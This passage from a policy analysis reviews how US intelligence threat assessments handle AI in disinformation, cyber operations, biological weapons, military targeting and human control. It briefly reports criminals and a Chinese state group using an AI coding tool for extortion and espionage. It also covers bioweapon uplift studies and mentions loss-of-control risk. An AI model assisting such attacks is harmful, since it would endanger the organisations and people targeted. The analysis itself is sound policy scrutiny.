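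Both studies also measure persuasion, while much of what the agencies described has other purposes. A deepfake is meant to make people believe that an event happened. According to the agencies, Russia's election operations succeed if they spread distrust, even if no one changes their vote. A government that uses AI to track dissidents doesn't need to persuade them. The findings are therefore a reason to worry less about large numbers of voters being persuaded, but they provide little evidence about these other uses.

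Evidence from real operations suggests that AI has increased the volume of disinformation, but there is little proof that it has had an effect. In September 2024, ODNI officials called AI an "accelerant" of malign influence that had not yet revolutionized it, and said that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country. Researchers at Reset Tech and Check First, two groups that track disinformation, counted 230 pieces of content from a pro-Russian campaign known as Operation Overload in the year to June 2024, and 587 in the eight months to May 2025. Most of the later pieces were made with AI tools. These counts do not show whether anyone believed the content.

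The Chinese case is more worrying for later elections. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appeared to be building AI-driven propaganda aimed at individuals. The documents indicated that GoLaxy had collected profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The researchers linked the company to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan but had no evidence of a US campaign, and GoLaxy denied running a bot network. Even so, the agencies had this material to assess before the 2026 midterms, if only to tell Congress that the danger remained potential.

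### A changed threat or a changed priority?

The available counts of operations found by outside researchers and technology companies went up, whereas a shrinking threat should have led them to find fewer or weaker ones. The 2026 edition does not explain why the agencies dropped their 2025 forecast, although their analytic standards call on analysts to explain changes in judgment. Allied governments also remained concerned. The day before the Senate hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level."

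If the agencies had instead changed their priorities, the subject would disappear from the public text while outside evidence held steady or grew, and the staff and offices assigned to it would shrink at about the same time. This is closer to what happened between early 2025 and March 2026. The pattern would be the same whether the new priority was a sound judgment about scarce resources or a political choice. The omission may also have been less deliberate, because with fewer people collecting and comparing reports of foreign influence, the agencies may have known less and had less to say.

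Members of the intelligence committees are better placed than the public to tell these apart. They can ask whether the classified annex covers the subject, how many analysts still work on it full time, and whether anyone drafted a passage that was later cut. They can also ask for the assessment of the midterms. If the executive order Trump signed in 2018 is still in force, the Director must assess foreign interference within 45 days after a federal election, which means by December 18 for the vote on November 3, 2026. The public may have to wait longer, since the agencies didn't release a declassified assessment of the 2022 midterms until December 2023.

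## AI in cyber attacks, biological threats and weapons

The 2026 assessment leaves out AI-driven disinformation but still covers AI's military uses and, in half a sentence, its role in cyber attacks. The agencies had little to remove about AI and biological weapons, because the previous two editions had not connected the two.

### From computer viruses to half a sentence

At the Senate hearing in January 2019, Director Dan Coats treated cyber attacks and AI as separate subjects. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript (2019), he called the cyber capabilities of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cheap and increasingly potent. He mentioned AI only at the end, in a list of technologies likely to create "new and unforeseen challenges to our health, economy, and security." NDU Press quoted an equally general sentence from that year's written report, which forecast AI systems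 with "national security implications." In 2021, ODNI judged that Chinese cyber attacks could at least cause local, temporary disruptions to American infrastructure, but did not mention AI as part of that ability.

The U.S. Intelligence Community was more concrete in 2024, when it listed "AI-generated computer viruses" among the "unintended consequences" of progress in AI. That label fits the companies that build the models better than the people who misuse them, who usually create viruses deliberately. The agencies did not say who was likely to create such viruses or when. In a separate passage on cybercrime, they reported that cheap, anonymous online services and growing specialization among criminals were "lowering the technical bar for entry." A model that writes code can lower it further, but the agencies did not make that connection.

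The only phrase in the 2025 edition that might link AI to hacking is "enable attack networks," which appears in the U.S. Intelligence Community's list of what the PLA probably planned to do with language models. The phrase could refer to networks of computers used for hacking or to networks of fake accounts. The second reading is at least as plausible because the rest of the list is about deception.

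In half a sentence of the 2026 AI subsection, the agencies wrote that AI has the potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations." The cyber section, four pages later, covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, criminals and politically motivated hackers without mentioning AI. There the agencies reported that ransomware groups, which extort money by locking or stealing data, were shifting to faster, higher-volume attacks, and that North Korean IT workers were using false credentials to get jobs at unwitting companies. AI can help with both, and in August 2025 the AI company Anthropic had already described North Koreans using its Claude models to get and keep such jobs.

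The introduction to the 2026 edition presents AI as a force that affects every threat, but AI does not appear in the sections on cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. Defense One described AI in this edition as cutting across all the other threats, and the BISI review, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), similarly called it a "structural force" reshaping competition in every domain at once. Both descriptions fit the introduction but not the report's structure.

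### The extortion case

In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that AI "will likely accelerate" threats in the cyber domain. She added that attackers and defenders would both use AI to become faster and more effective. The agencies' written assessment does not include the forecast or give a likelihood.

Gabbard's example was an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from governments, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions in several countries. She did not say who they were. The prepared text released by ODNI (2026) describes the case in almost the same words and also names no country, but Defense One reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation.

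The details match a case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. It did not attribute the operation to China or any other state. Therefore, neither version of Gabbard's statement nor the apparent original source supports Defense One's description.

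The reporter may have confused it with a second case, which Anthropic made public in November 2025. The company attributed that case with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

For a report on foreign threats, the Chinese case was the better example. It involved a government the agencies call the most active cyber threat to the United States, and it had been public for four months by the report's information cutoff. Neither Gabbard's statement nor the written report's passages on AI and cyber threats mentions it. The agencies may have doubted Anthropic's account or wanted to keep their own knowledge of the group secret. They may also have preferred an example that would not embarrass Beijing during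 a trade truce.

### The dispute over unnamed hackers

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, criticized the same vagueness about attackers. But Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, gave the analysis of cyber threats "a strong grade." They also praised the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries and connecting them to the defense of critical infrastructure. The praise is generous, because the technology chapter never mentions critical infrastructure and has only half a sentence on AI in cyber operations.

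They complained that the agencies hedged on specific current operations, especially two Chinese campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon has gained access to American infrastructure that China could disrupt in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon broke into US telecommunications networks. Kozlowskyj also considered the campaigns' absence a significant omission.

Emilio Iasiello, a longtime cyber intelligence analyst, defended the agencies in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. He argued that a public report should show the government's priorities and not describe individual hacking groups. Companies at risk already get details through the Department of Homeland Security, he wrote, and anyone else can read indictments and official advisories. He also warned that overemphasizing cyber threats could distort decisions about money and attention.

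Iasiello is right that general wording is not new. In 2024 the agencies described Chinese operations against infrastructure in Guam without naming the group behind them. But they named both campaigns in 2025, so secrecy cannot explain why the names are missing from the 2026 edition. In that edition the agencies still say that China and Russia continue "pre-positioning" for attacks on the United States. Without the names, though, readers cannot follow a particular campaign from one year to the next, which they would need to do to judge whether AI has made a known group faster or harder to detect.

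### More flaws than anyone can fix

The assessment looks mainly at the year ahead, and within eight months of its release AI had sharply increased the number of software vulnerabilities being recorded. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reported that the year's count of new vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent.

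Even if attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the total doubles. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. But defenders know about recorded flaws, and finding a flaw is the first step toward repairing it. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume.

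Few software makers have Microsoft's resources. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses AI to find flaws in other organizations' software, and the company keeps a public ledger of the results. In a critical review of the ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Some repairs may take time to reach the ledger, but the figures suggest that the shortage is now of people to fix flaws rather than ways to find them.

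The agencies were right that AI would affect both attack and defense. They did not warn that it could help much more with finding flaws than with fixing them, which would have been more useful to Congress, since it funds cyber defense. However, these figures count flaws, not foreign attacks, so they cannot show whether China or Russia became more dangerous during the year. Much of the surge also comes from defenders using American models, which is awkward for foreign intelligence agencies to cover.

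### Biological weapons without AI

The agencies' language on biological weapons has changed little since 2019, when Coats told senators that "dual use technologies," which have both civilian and military uses, were making such weapons easier to develop. He mentioned AI later, as a separate subject. According to a summary by the trade newsletter WTTL, the 2023 edition names bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data), synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. The 2024 and 2026 editions repeat these four. The 2025 edition covers biological weapons country by country, also without mentioning AI.

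The one clear link between AI and weapons of this kind is the 2024 reference to "new chemical weapons." Urbina and colleagues (2022) had already raised that possibility in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, reporting that a model built to find medicines had proposed about 40,000 possibly toxic molecules in under six hours. Someone would still have to make and deliver the substance, but the danger is closely related to AI's ability to make drug discovery faster and cheaper, which the agencies praised in the same 2024 section. The 2026 edition says only that AI could "aid in weapons and systems design," without specifying any kind of weapon.

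The agencies' list may already cover specialized AI tools for designing proteins or reading genomes, because it includes bioinformatics, which arguably now depends heavily on machine learning. It does not cover the possibility that has most worried AI companies, that a general chatbot could guide someone with little training through work that once required an expert.

The best direct test of that worry gave a reassuring but inconclusive result. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out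 a meaningful effect. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make such weapons. In the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but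 doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic is judging its own products, and its decision to treat a threshold as reached is partly a precaution.

Caution is a reasonable explanation for leaving AI out of the discussion of government programs. A state with trained scientists and its own laboratories gains little from a chatbot, and the evidence in early 2026 was mixed. But AI would make the most difference to people without such resources. The 2026 section on weapons of mass destruction discusses only governments, and the terrorism section describes lone attackers at length but does not discuss biological weapons. Leaving out AI's potential help to such attackers therefore looks more like a gap than a cautious judgment. If the agencies thought AI was unlikely to help an untrained attacker within a year, they could have said so in one sentence, using their standard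 terms for likelihood. The classified annex may contain such a judgment.

### AI on the battlefield

The agencies have been more willing to discuss conventional weapons. In 2024 they reported that China's military was researching AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems. It was also developing and deploying technology to process information "at scale and machine speed," so that commanders could plan and act faster. The agencies described the uses of AI only as research and did not say how well any worked. They also noted that China lacked recent experience of war, which matters for AI because a system that performs well in exercises may fail against an enemy that tries to deceive it.

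In 2025 the agencies reported that Russia had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine, and that its use of AI would probably improve its tactics in any future war with the United States or its NATO allies. They still called Russia's AI applications "nascent" and noted that its chipmakers could make only 65-nanometer chips, generations behind the leading chipmakers. The agencies were therefore more concerned about what Russian forces were learning from using AI in combat than about the quality of the AI.

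By 2026 the emphasis had moved from particular countries to war in general. The agencies wrote that AI had "already been employed in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking," which they called a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare. In a later chapter they wrote that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged." Both statements can be true if AI changes the speed of war more than its principles. In the later chapter the agencies also forecast that drones combined with commercial satellite images and AI will put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. This could matter more to American forces than another improvement in Chinese missiles, because it would give weaker opponents an ability that only a few countries used to have.

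The agencies do not name the conflicts or armies in their sentence on targeting. The United States was one of the countries using AI this way. The US-Israeli war on Iran had begun on February 28, two weeks before the agencies' cutoff for information. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

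AI's role in that strike is still disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

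The agencies could not have assessed the Minab strike in a report with a mid-March cutoff, and judging American operations is not their job. But the case shows that the phrase "influence targeting" leaves out important risks. A system can speed up the choice of targets without improving the information behind it, and officers who must approve hundreds of strikes a day have less time to notice that a map is out of date.

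### What human control covers

The 2026 edition addresses this kind of danger in two sentences. In the first, the agencies insist that "humans maintain control of the machines" and decide what AI does. In the second, which follows a list of AI's uses in targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, they call for "careful human engineering" to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before these uses become widespread. At the hearing, Gabbard warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people."

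These sentences give policy advice, which is unusual in an intelligence assessment. Iasiello praised the 2026 edition for keeping a clear line between informing policy and shaping it, but here it crosses that line. The advice is also too general to guide anyone. "Control" could mean that a person approves each strike, that a person can stop a system after it starts, or only that people design and test it well. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which allows some weapons to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI subsection doesn't mention the directive or the presidents' affirmation.

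The 2026 assessment also does not explain how people might lose control of AI, and it gives no example or estimate of likelihood. In 2019 the agencies were more specific. They expected people to trust AI systems with more autonomy and more decisions, and warned of unexpected interactions between systems. The 2026 assessment does not mention AI accidents either, although the agencies added a warning that year about the unintentional release of pathogens.

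The largest omission is loss of control over AI systems built in the United States. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which Yoshua Bengio and an international group of experts wrote with the backing of some 30 countries, treats loss of control as a risk in its own right and says experts disagree widely about its likelihood. Since American companies make the most capable models, a serious failure could well begin with one of them. Because the agencies have a foreign mandate, they can fairly leave others to test American models. But Gabbard's warning was not limited to foreign machines, and the mandate does not explain why the agencies said so little about foreign ones. They could assess how carefully China and Russia test military AI before using it and whether commanders there can override it, but the AI passages of 2024, 2025 and 2026 address neither question.
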